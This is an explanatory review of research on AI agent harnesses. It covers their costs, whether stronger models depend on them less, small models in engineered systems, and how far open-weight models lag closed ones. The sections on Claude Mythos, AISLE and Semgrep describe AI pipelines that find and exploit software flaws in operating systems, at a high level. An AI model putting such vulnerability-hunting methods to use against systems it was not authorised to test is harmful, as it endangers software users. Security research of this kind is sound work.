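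More expensive harnesses sometimes get better results, but not always. In the tests by Yao and colleagues with GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost three times as much as OpenClaw and scored 6.6 points lower. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues with GLM 5.1, GenericAgent solved 220 of the 350 bugs for $86, or 39 cents per solved bug. Hermes Agent, the most accurate harness, solved 256 for $389, so each of the 36 additional solutions cost about $8.50.

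## Do stronger models need less of a harness?

So far, models have taken over some of the harness's functions, but stronger models are not reliably less sensitive to the choice of harness. Many parts of a harness exist because some model did something badly, and better models should make those parts unnecessary, which is a reason to expect harness effects to shrink with each generation. This would happen mainly through reinforcement learning inside a harness, which strengthens habits that score well with the harness's tools, such as rerunning the tests after an edit. *Fragments* (2026), a column on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, reports that people with a feel for how language models work mostly doubt that harnesses will become unnecessary.

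### Parts that developers removed

Step-by-step prompting and compaction both began in the harness and later became part of training. Anthropic has described several other cases from an engineer's work on a harness that builds whole applications. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work early when it seemed to be running out of context. Compaction didn't fix this, so the harness periodically cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with handover notes. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, so the engineer dropped the resets.

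The next version split the work into sprints of one feature each, and a separate evaluator agent tested the application after every sprint. With Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints, and the model worked coherently for more than two hours without them. The evaluator now ran only at the end, but it still found serious gaps in a music program, such as a record button that recorded nothing. The engineer also kept the planner, which expands a one-line request into a specification, because the model built less ambitious applications without it.

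The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth using only on tasks the model can't yet do reliably alone, and that better models change which harnesses are useful but not how many. An earlier attempt to remove many parts of the harness at once had made the results worse. This is one person's experience with a few builds.

### Results that support the hypothesis

In October 2026, Naresh Jain had coding agents build the same web service ten times under each of four conditions, according to Foma's *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent. Jain's "harness" was a layer on top of an ordinary coding agent. It supplied machine-readable specifications with worked examples, and instructions for testing the service against them. A run succeeded if the service passed 178 acceptance tests that the agent never saw.

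| Model | Without the extra layer | With the extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 of 10, about $0.41 a run | 10 of 10, about $2.68 a run |
| GPT-6 Luna (cheaper) | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10, about $0.27 a run |

Luna's improvement is unlikely to be luck, since chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand. Its failed runs passed about 95 per cent of the tests but got details wrong, such as which code to return when an order timed out. The specifications included worked examples of such failures, so part of the gain may come from that extra information rather than the checking.

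Sol already passed every test, so it could not improve, but a harder service might have shown a benefit for Sol too. The extra layer also may not have been the cheapest way to make Luna reliable. At a 30 per cent success rate, Luna needs 3.3 attempts on average to succeed once. The layer made Sol's runs 6.6 times as expensive. If it raised Luna's costs by the same factor, rerunning Luna without the layer until the acceptance tests passed would have cost about half as much as using the layer.

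The software company Ramp tested the same models in their developers' own harnesses and in a generic harness that offers only a shell. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) lists the three largest and three smallest performance losses in the generic harness, next to each model's score on a general intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Intelligence index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change |
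|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

Across 13 models, micjm found that stronger models tended to lose less, with a p-value of 0.051. The index explains about 30 per cent of the variation in losses and leaves most of it unexplained. Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, yet Terra lost 9 points more. The two strongest models in the table are both from Anthropic, so their results could reflect how that company trains its models as much as how capable they are.

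### Results that contradict it

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four harnesses on 67 office tasks that mix several languages. Scores range from 0 to 1, and each is the best of three runs.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.698 (Codex) | 0.923 (Claude Code) | 0.225 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.612 (Codex) | 0.800 (Hermes) | 0.188 |
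| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.673 (OpenClaw) | 0.793 (Claude Code) | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.708 (OpenClaw) | 0.797 (Codex) | 0.089 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.823 (Hermes) | 0.887 (Codex) | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.742 (Hermes) | 0.801 (Claude Code) | 0.059 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.794 (OpenClaw) | 0.837 (Hermes) | 0.043 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.781 (Codex) | 0.790 (Hermes) | 0.009 |

Opus 4.8 scored highest and was also the most sensitive to its harness. GPT-5.5, another frontier model, was among the least sensitive. Both Claude models did worst in Codex, which OpenAI designed for its own models. Taking the best of three attempts at each task narrows Opus 4.8's range across harnesses to 0.141, so part of that range comes from inconsistent runs.

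*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) directly tested whether stronger models depend less on their harness. The prediction, registered before any data were collected, was that three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) would show smaller performance gaps between harnesses than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The harnesses were a plain ReAct loop, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater. The 139 questions came from GAIA's two easier levels.

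On Level 1, the results roughly fit the prediction, with gaps of 4 to 13 points for the frontier models and 23 for Haiku. On the harder Level 2, the gaps were 20 points for Haiku, 17 for Gemini, 14 for Opus, 10 for Sonnet and 6 for GPT-5.5. A software fault crashed some runs. When Starace left those out instead of counting them as wrong answers, the gap doubled to 28 points for Opus and rose to 22 for Sonnet. Starace rejects the prediction and concludes that a model's family matters more than its strength.

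The 28-point figure probably overestimates the harness effect. The ReAct loop, which fell behind with Opus, had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool. Only about four fifths of the Opus runs on Level 2 finished in those two harnesses. If long runs on difficult questions crashed more often, excluding the crashed runs inflates those harnesses' scores. Starace also switched reasoning off for every model, which may have made explicit planning more useful than usual. But even the uncorrected gap of 14 points for Opus is larger than Sonnet's 10.

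### The distance between model and task

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to, because the benefit of a harness depends on how difficult the task is for the model. Suppose a harness adds 1 to the log-odds of success on every task. It would raise a 5 per cent success rate to 12.5 per cent, a 50 per cent rate to 73, and a 95 per cent rate to 98. A model gains most on tasks it completes about half the time. A stronger model therefore gains less on easy tasks but can gain more on hard ones.

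Jain's Sol was at the top of this range, and Kim and colleagues tested models at the lower end. Before any extra training, GPT-5 Mini completed 17 per cent of the hardest household chores with terse tool descriptions and 61 per cent in a richer harness. Two small Qwen models completed almost none of these chores in most of the harnesses. Across all the chores, the strongest of the three models gained the most from the richer harness.

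Even the best models still need a harness to check their work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models chains of 20 programming requests in the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent. Each request built on the code left by the previous one, and hidden tests checked the work without showing the agent the results. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, completed 84 per cent of the requests but only 67 per cent of the chains, because it often left mistakes in place and built on them. When the models reviewed finished code, they judged correctly whether it worked only 53 per cent of the time.

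Cuadron and Gupta then told the agent whenever a request had failed and allowed one repair. Average chain completion rose from 51 to 59 per cent, and individual models gained 1 to 22 points. A harness can give such feedback only if suitable tests already exist, and here the projects' developers had written them.

### Fit between model and harness

Training inside a harness can also make a model depend on that harness. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how to train this way without changing the harness. The harness normally sends its requests to a company's servers, but Polar redirects them to the model in training and records every token the model writes. When the agent finishes, tests score its code, and the scores serve as rewards for standard reinforcement learning. The training algorithm ignores text the harness added, such as instructions and error messages, because the model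 didn't write it.

Researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 293 programming tasks in four harnesses, then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

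The model could already program before training, since it solved a third of the tasks in two of the harnesses. Xu and colleagues think it did badly in Codex because the tool format was unfamiliar. In Qwen Code, made by the model's own developer, it had little left to learn. Training reduced the difference between the best and worst harness from 31 points to 14.

A trained model can do worse than it did before training if the tool format changes afterwards. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 13 simple tools, such as "Go", and then merged these into five broader tools that did the same things. With terse tool descriptions, the trained model's success rate was 2.7 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent for the same model before training. Models trained this way often called tools that didn't exist, such as "GoTo". A model trained with a different method and rich descriptions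 kept most of its skill, falling from 86.9 to 69.6 per cent, perhaps because the descriptions had taught it to read the instructions instead of memorizing the commands.

Frontier models have habits of this kind too. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in PI, a sparse harness whose shell has no default limit. Kimi K3 once ran a command in PI that never returned, and the run sat idle until its 40 minutes were up. On the same task, openJiuwen stopped a similar command after five minutes and reported the timeout, and Kimi found the mistake. In OpenHands, Kimi repeatedly called the editing tool without the text to be written, so the harness ended 48 runs. Kimi avoided this problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing.

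Models do not always score highest in their own developer's harness. Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks used by Li and colleagues, but GPT-6 Astra did not get its highest score in Codex on any of them.

Training a model in many harnesses reduces its dependence on any one of them. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) made three versions each of five harness components, including the tool interface and context handling, which can be combined into 243 harnesses. They trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in a single harness and gave another copy the same amount of training across 18 harnesses.

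| Test harness | Trained in one harness | Trained in 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| The single training harness | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| 18 unseen combinations | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| Claude Code (unseen) | 46.0 | 49.6 |

The two copies perform equally well in the original harness, but in the unseen combinations the first loses almost 12 points and the second only 1. Varied training can therefore make a model less sensitive to the harness without making it stronger. If frontier developers train their best models in more harnesses, anyone relying on comparisons like Ramp's would mistake an effect of variety for an effect of strength. More variety is not always better, though. When Bai and colleagues trained a smaller model in all 243 harnesses, it did worse than when they trained it in the 18 with the same budget.

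### Models that write harnesses

Models can now also improve harnesses. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, working in Claude Code, rewrote harnesses for other models and for itself. It read the code, scores and full logs of earlier attempts, worked out why they had failed, and wrote new versions. A program tested these and saved the results for the next round. A typical search tried about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds without changing the weights of the model inside them.

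Seeing the logs helped Opus find a much better harness. On a text classification task, the best harness scored 56.7 per cent on the tasks used for the search when Opus had the logs, compared with 41.3 per cent when it had only earlier code and scores. On separate test questions, the chosen harness scored 48.6 per cent, compared with 40.9 per cent for the best harness designed by people.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search started from two existing harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. Lee and colleagues took the other harnesses' scores from the public leaderboard.

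| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 27.5% |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | 28.3% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 33.7% |
| Found by Meta-Harness | 76.4% | 37.6% |

For Opus, the new harness's improvement over Terminus-KIRA amounts to one or two of the 89 tasks, and it may partly reflect overfitting because the search used the same tasks as the final test. The larger differences in the table count against the idea that stronger models need less of a harness. Moving from Claude Code to the new harness added 18 points for Opus and 10 for the weaker Haiku, and moving from Terminus 2 to Terminus-KIRA added 12 for Opus and 5 for Haiku.

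Whether such gains should be credited to the model or the system depends on the question. *AutoDesign* (2026), which improves harnesses for design work in a similar way, credits the system because the model's weights stay fixed. That is the right answer when comparing finished products, since a harness still works without the model that wrote it. For example, a harness that Opus wrote for mathematics problems raised the scores of four models that were not used in the search.

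Some of the credit for progress over time should go to the model. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved greatly, so a better model produced the better harness. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) makes the two harder to separate by training a model with 8 billion parameters to edit its own harness while it solves tasks. That model performs about as well as Meta-Harness on text classification, and its skill at improving the harness is in its weights. Lee and colleagues tried only one model as the writer of the harness. Repeating their search with weaker models would show how much of the gain depends on the model that writes it.

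## Can a small model in a good system match a frontier model?

A small model in a good system can match a frontier model on some tasks, mainly those where software can divide the work into separate pieces and check the results easily. The best-known dispute about this is in computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

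Stanislav Fort replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis, and that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". Fort founded AISLE, a security firm that sells such a system.

### AISLE's test

Fort tested eight models on a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in another operating system, FreeBSD. Each model's prompt included only the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained the flaw, with an explanation of what the function does and which of its inputs come from the network. Each model answered once, without tools. The models were GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, Codestral 2508 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

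The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on how a computer compares very large numbers. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure. A third test used a short program that looks unsafe but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b got this right, while GPT-OSS-120b and many larger models from OpenAI and Anthropic got it wrong.

A reader then noticed that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a flaw in FreeBSD's corrected code. In response, Fort ran six of the models three times on each version.

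| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Wrongly flagged the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Three of the models reported a flaw every time, whichever version they were given. A program that always answered "flawed" would get the same result. Fort argues that the rest of the system has to catch such errors, but this test used the models alone.

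### Finding a flaw in a whole code base

Critics, including a commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, objected that recognizing a flaw in a selected function is much easier than finding it in a whole code base. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what these models would achieve in an unaided scan, partly because some prompts contained hints.

False alarms matter much more in a large search. Suppose 50 of the 35,000 files in an operating system's core contain a serious flaw. A scanner that finds 80 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other files would produce 40 correct warnings and 699 false ones. These figures are invented, apart from the total number of files.

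*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, another security company, tested whether five models could find the flaw when given either the whole file or the single function, with eight runs per model in each case. With the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in 1 of 40 runs for the OpenBSD flaw and 2 of 40 for the FreeBSD flaw. With only the FreeBSD function, the three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) identified the flaw in all 24 runs. Narrowing the search therefore helped large models as well as small ones.

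In *System Over Model*, Fort answers the objection with a simple scanner that gets no hints about where to look. A cheap model first writes a briefing on each file, covering details such as where outside data enters. A second call searches the file for flaws, guided by examples of common types. The model then reviews each warning sceptically over several rounds, in which it can search the rest of the code, and a final call decides whether to keep the warning. The scanner never runs the code it examines.

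Fort tested six models in the scanner on the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the corrected file in 1 of 18. GPT-OSS-20b, which had earlier flagged the corrected function every time, never did so in the scanner, though it missed the real flaw once. Reviewing warnings can evidently help even when a weak model reviews its own. However, the count of false alarms seems to cover only warnings about this one flaw, so the scanner may have raised others in the same file.

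Both companies tested GPT-5.4. It found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs with Fort's scanner, but in only two of eight with Semgrep's plain prompt. This suggests that the harness matters a lot, although the samples are tiny and Semgrep gave full credit only for a model's main finding.

Fort then used an even cheaper model, GPT-5.4-nano, to scan FreeBSD's entire core of about 35,000 files. Hundreds of warnings remained after the automatic review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with coding assistants and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. One memory error had been in the code for about 26 years.

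This shows that a very cheap model can find new flaws in a large code base without being told where they are, but not that the scanner would have found everything Mythos found. In a full scan, Fort would have examined Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw only if it ranked among the top 30 to 40 of several hundred warnings. The scanner also reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's own commercial system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

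### The full task with different models

Anthropic's findings also came from a system. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic's harness puts the program and its source code in an isolated container. Claude ranks the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain a flaw, and separate agents start on the most promising ones. Each agent reads code, runs the program to test for suspected flaws and writes a report. A final agent checks whether the reported flaw is real and important. Fort points out that this closely resembles AISLE's approach. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes using the same steps in an open-source harness.

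A better model still helped a great deal. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which neither of the other models did.

Niels Provos, who added the flawed OpenBSD code in 1998, tried different models in one harness. *Finding zero days with any model* (APNIC, 2026) describes the harness, in which a coordinating agent works from a written journal and sends specialized agents to form and test hypotheses. The coordinating agent never reads the code under investigation. After Provos improved the harness, Opus 4.6 found a new flaw in a media program, and the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in another library. Both models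 needed human help to establish how serious the flaws were. A smaller model, a distilled version of Qwen 3.5, could not run the workflow. Provos concludes that the quality of the model "sets the floor" for what a harness can achieve.

These searches also show why price per token is a poor guide to total cost.

| Search | Main model | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, 1,000 runs | Mythos Preview | under $20,000 | several dozen findings |
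| FreeBSD and OpenBSD cores, plus Fort's other tests | GPT-5.4-nano | under $100 | hundreds of warnings from FreeBSD alone |
| One investigation by Provos | Opus 4.6 | about $150 | report on one code base |
| One investigation by Provos | Sonnet 4.6 | about $30 | report on one code base |
| One investigation by Provos | GLM 5.1 | similar to Sonnet | report on one code base |

GLM is cheaper than Sonnet per token but used 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for Sonnet. Fort's $100 scan cost leaves out the time people spent reviewing warnings. If an expert earning $100 an hour spent two hours on each of 35 warnings (invented figures), the review would cost $7,000, 70 times the cost of the scan. A model that raises fewer false alarms can therefore be worth a much higher price per token.

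Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds that Mythos was clearly ahead of the earlier trend in turning flaws into working attacks, by about seven months, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is less clear. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations rose to more than three times their 2025 level, but spending on the search also rose, with Anthropic offering up to $100 million in credits. In curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found only one minor security flaw. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in this kind of work are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

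Fort later claimed that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws, though not at general reasoning or at building attacks. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* counts flaws publicly credited to AISLE, including 20 of the 23 that OpenSSL disclosed in three releases up to April 2026. This is good evidence that a system can find important flaws without Mythos, but it doesn't show that small models are enough, because AISLE uses a range of models, including some of Anthropic's. The public count also favours AISLE, which started in 2025. When Anthropic announced Mythos, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws it had found, so most were still secret.

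### When a system can replace model strength

A system can make up for a weaker model when the task splits into parts, the results are easy to check, and a mistake in one part doesn't affect the others. Searching for flaws often meets all these conditions. A scanner can treat each file separately, and missing a flaw in one file doesn't affect the rest. An agent can check for memory errors by running the program with a tool that detects invalid memory use. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had produced using such checks, and all the flaws were real.

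Other tasks require every step in a chain to be right. Over 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 82 per cent of tasks (0.99²⁰), and one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). The next table shows the results of adding a checker that examines each step and allows one retry if it finds an error.

| Checker | Model at 99% per step | Model at 95% per step |
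|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% |
| Catches half the errors | 90% | 59% |
| Catches every error | 99.8% | 95% |

With a perfect checker, the weaker model beats the stronger one working alone and needs only about one extra step per task. If the checker catches only half the errors, the weaker model still falls well short of the stronger one. The calculation assumes that the checker never rejects a correct step and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. The second assumption is optimistic because models often repeat their mistakes.

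A good system shrinks the stronger model's advantage but doesn't remove it, because the stronger model can use the same checker. Even so, a 95 per cent success rate may be enough for some uses.

### Small models as personal assistants

Outside security, *OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models that run on a user's own computer can replace Claude Opus 4.6 as a personal assistant. When Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, replaced Opus in OpenClaw, a harness set up for Opus, the score fell from 96.0 to 62.3 per cent on PinchBench, a set of 23 everyday tasks such as handling email and calendars. Redesigning the prompts, tools and settings around the same small model raised the score to 88.4 per cent.

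The result was less favourable on GAIA, whose questions often require a chain of searches and inferences. The score fell from 58.0 to 19.2 per cent and recovered only to 41.5 per cent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the limits of a 9-billion-parameter model.

They then had frontier models read records of the small model's failures and propose changes to the whole system, and kept only the changes that passed a separate test. The table shows three of the eight benchmarks and the average for all eight.

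| Model | PinchBench | Programming | GAIA | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 93.9% | 62.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 78.6% | 55.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before the search | 96.8% | 48.5% | 35.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after the search | 100% | 83.0% | 47.3% | 82.3% |

The paper's headline gap of 3.2 points to Opus is for the 122-billion-parameter model. After the search, the 9-billion-parameter model came even closer on average, but the system explains only part of that result. The search could also retrain the model, and on programming, 44 per cent of the accepted changes concerned the model itself. Frontier models also helped design the system. The small model's system was tuned for each benchmark using the best of three frontier advisers, while Opus had no comparable tuning. In the Meta-Harness experiments, a similar search helped Opus more than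 it helped a weaker model.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that a query costs about 800 times less on a local model than on Opus, where it costs $0.009. That figure leaves out hardware, electricity and the search, which costs about $16 per benchmark. They price a computer that can run the 122-billion-parameter model at $3,499. At 100 queries a day, Opus would cost 90 cents daily, so the computer would take more than ten years to pay for itself, even with free electricity.

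The computer pays for itself sooner if queries are longer. At the prices Fort lists for Opus 4.6, $0.009 buys at most 1,800 input tokens. A query with 32,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, the size Saad-Falcon and colleagues used to test hardware, would cost 26 cents. At 100 such queries a day, the computer would pay for itself in about four and a half months.

### Systems that combine several models

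Some products use a small model to manage larger ones. In *Sakana Fugu*, the Japanese company Sakana AI describes a small language model it trained to decide when to call other companies' models. The company claims that the more powerful version, Fugu Ultra, performs as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on demanding benchmarks. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) notes that Fugu depends on the models it calls, which included Claude Opus in Sakana's tests. Fugu's results are evidence that coordinating several models can work better than using one alone, but they don't show that a small model can replace the larger ones.

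Microsoft's security system, MDASH, also combines several models. Some agents look for flaws and others debate whether each finding is real. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes the approach in terms close to Fort's: "The model is one input. The system is the product." GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* reports that MDASH beat Mythos on a security benchmark.

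Microsoft later added a small specialized model that handles up to 90 per cent of the tasks and leaves the hardest to large models. In *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, Microsoft claims comparable performance at half the cost of leading models. If the comparison is with using large models for everything, moving nine tenths of the tasks to a cheaper model saved only half the cost. The hardest tenth, which still goes to large models, would then account for up to half of the original cost.

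## What does the gap between open-weight and closed models show?

Anyone can run an open-weight model in the same harness as a closed one, with the same tools and token budget. If the closed model still does better, the difference comes from the models themselves or from how well each fits the harness.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro and several closed models in the same plain ReAct loop. On PortBench, a non-public test in which an agent rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The 34-point gap to GPT-5.5 is several times larger than most gaps between two working harnesses with the same model. The fit between harness and model can still matter, though. Iozzo reports in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding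 gap* that a good harness closed most of the gap to Claude Opus in finding software bugs.

### How to measure a lag in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures lag as the number of days between when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score and when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days.

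The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December it had reached 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The result therefore depends on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open model overtook it, the lag had grown to about 195 days by early November, when K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the daily lag from January to May 2026, which gives four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

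Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of resampled results. This rule is generous because uncertainty about the scores shortens the estimated lag. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's would raise the average lag to six months.

### Current estimates

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results for cybersecurity and for a test about photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models* combines 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. For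 each benchmark, it records when the first closed model and the first open model passed a given score.

| Estimate | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | general index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | general index | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
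| Epoch AI, September 2026 | furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics | about 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Much of the spread in estimates of the gap comes from the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched closed models about two months older. On AISI's 70 short security tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. On CAISI's tests, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months older.

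### Tests that favour followers

Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or by training on similar tasks. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model came within 12 points of Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 19 points on the non-public PortBench. CAISI rated its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

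Saturated tests also hide differences. GLM-5.2 scored between 95 and 99 per cent on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, and so did nearly every other model. CAISI therefore doesn't simply average the scores. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A task that every model solves has little influence on the comparison. After rescaling, each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

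Private tests can overstate the gap between open and closed models. To protect the questions, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve them badly. *How far behind are open models* also notes that OpenAI has had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which may have inflated OpenAI's scores.

Models with equal scores can also use different amounts of compute at run time. Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with a median of 63 million, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Running the tests with Kimi still cost 29 per cent less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi was the slowest model in the comparison.

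All the estimates in the table concern published models, so they understate how far the leading companies are ahead internally. For example, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so an open model that matched it would look four months closer if the tester counted from the release instead of the announcement. Anthropic's restricted launch of Claude Mythos Preview is another example.

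### Is the gap closing?

AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity has narrowed. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose slightly, from three months for 2023–2025 to four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

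In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI (early scaling, reasoning and agents), measured by the time they take to match the era's first closed model. Closed companies have better models by then, so this time can halve while open models remain just as far behind the current leader.

A trend from one index can be misleading. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that the gap between open-weight and closed models would vanish on that date. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on 3 December.

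### How much less compute the followers use

Estimates of training compute are better for open models than for closed ones, because developers of open models usually publish the number of parameters and training tokens. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, and those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Weights | Release | Training compute (operations) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
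| GPT-4 | closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | closed | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
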